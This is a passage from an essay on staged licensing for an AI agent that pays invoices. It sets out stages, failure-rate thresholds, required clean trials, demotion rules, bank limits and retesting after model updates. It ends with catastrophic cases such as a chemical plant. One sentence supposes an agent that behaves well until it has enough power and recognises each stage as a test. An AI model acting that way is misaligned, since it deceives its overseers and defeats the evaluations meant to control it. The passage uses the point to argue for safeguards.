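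Other people may change their behavior when supervision ends. If fraudsters find out that nobody checks a company's payments below $500, they will send it invoices for $499. The company's record from the supervised stage would contain hardly any of these, even if it covered every invoice that arrived.

### A licence for the invoice agent

The company could combine these elements in a licence with four stages. A failure is a payment to the wrong account, a payment of the wrong amount or a duplicate payment. The thresholds are illustrative. The coverage targets refer to the factors the company defined earlier, such as payment tools and faults, and include only the combinations each stage permits.

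| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Propose payments | Pay known suppliers up to $500 | Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 | Pay known suppliers up to $50,000 |
| Maximum loss per payment | None unless the clerk errs | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Tolerable failure rate per payment | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Clean trials needed to enter | 299 in simulation | 2,995 real invoices | 29,956 real invoices | 299,572 real invoices |
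| Coverage target | Every tool and fault at least once | Every pair of values, ten runs per test | Every combination of three values, ten runs per test | Every full combination, ten runs each |
| Share reviewed | 100% before payment | 100% the next day | Random 10%, plus all complaints | Random 10%, plus all complaints |
| Condition for demotion | Three failures in 100 proposals | Two failures in 1,000 payments | One failure | One failure |

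At each step from stage 2 onwards, the maximum loss rises tenfold and the tolerable failure rate falls tenfold, so the expected loss stays at or below 50 cents a payment, or $25 an hour. Each step also requires ten times as many clean trials as the one before.

Those trials must resemble the payments the next stage will allow. At stage 2 the agent still proposes payments above $500 for the clerk to approve, and these proposals supply the evidence for stage 3. If invoices between $500 and $5,000 make up a quarter of the total, collecting 29,956 of them takes 100 days instead of 25. It takes longer still if a few suppliers send most of them, because the effective number of trials is smaller.

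Stage 4 may be out of reach. A payment counts as a clean trial only if somebody has checked its outcome, and at stage 3 the clerk checks five an hour. Collecting 299,572 clean trials at that rate would take 6.8 years. The company could shorten this to about 250 days by matching every payment against suppliers' monthly statements, which would show missing or duplicate payments. Otherwise it should leave payments above $5,000 to the clerk.

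The company can replace the zero-failure rule for entry with a longer test that allows a few failures, but only before the stage begins.

Demotion should require much less evidence than promotion, because a mistaken demotion wastes only some of the clerk's time. At stage 2, an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments has about a 0.5% chance of two failures in any given 1,000. An agent that fails once in 100 payments reaches its second failure after an average of 200 payments, which take four hours, and the clerk finds out the next day.

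The limit on each payment does not cap the total loss from a fault that affects every payment. Such a fault could spoil 1,200 payments before the clerk's next review, worth up to $600,000 in total at stage 2. The company therefore also needs a daily limit on total payments at the bank. The bank should also block payments to accounts that are not on file, so that most wrong payments go to suppliers who will return the money.

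### After a model update

If the company replaces the agent's model, the old version's clean payments no longer put an upper bound on the new one's error rate. But the company still knows how often each type of invoice arrives, which situations its tests should cover and how many planted errors the clerk catches. The bank's blocks and limits also still work, because they don't depend on the model.

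Old invoices remain useful as tests because the company knows the right outcome for each, and 100 copies of the new version can process 29,956 of them in about six hours. However, these runs use a simulated bank, and they are valid tests only if the developer did not tune the new version on the same invoices.

To gather evidence from real work, the company can let the old version make the payments while the new one only proposes them. Where the two agree, the new version is wrong only if the old one is too, so the clerk can concentrate on the disagreements. This saves the clerk work but does not reduce the number of trials needed. If the two versions process 3,000 invoices and the new one is never wrong where the old one is right, the upper bound on the rate of new failures from the update is still one in 1,000.

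The old version's record can also justify some prior confidence in the new one, which can reduce the number of clean payments required. But the assessor needs a reason to believe that the update preserved the old behaviour, and that reason is easier to find when the update corrects a supplier list than when it replaces the model.

For a new model, the safest course is to return to stage 1 and advance again as the evidence allows. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the AI's safety parameters and for training it on clinical outcomes, but the agreement's three-phase review process has no step for restarting the count after such changes.

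### Harm that stages cannot contain

A staged licence works because the operator can learn from a failure and still withdraw the agent's permission in time. If a single failure would be catastrophic, withdrawing permission afterwards would not prevent the harm.

Suppose an agent controls the safety valves of a chemical plant, and one failure could kill hundreds of people. If each day is one trial, 29,956 days without a failure support an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 days. This testing would take 82 years at one plant, and a failure every 27 years would still be within the bound.

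Starting with fewer permissions does not solve this problem. An agent that only advises the plant's operator cannot open a valve, so its record shows how good its advice was but not what happens when it can open the valve without the operator. An agent that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise would also pass every earlier stage, since it can recognise each one as a test by the permissions it has.

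A fatal car crash is irreversible too, but regulators can still license cars in stages because one crash kills few people and regulators can stop the fleet afterwards. For the chemical plant, the operator would have to ensure that the agent cannot cause a disaster by itself, for example by installing a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the agent does. Staged licensing could then be used for the smaller failures that remain.

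The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly demands more evidence for riskier uses of AI, and is more reluctant to allow a trial where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse. So far, it has kept controlled substances, emergency care and patients in unstable condition out of the pilots.
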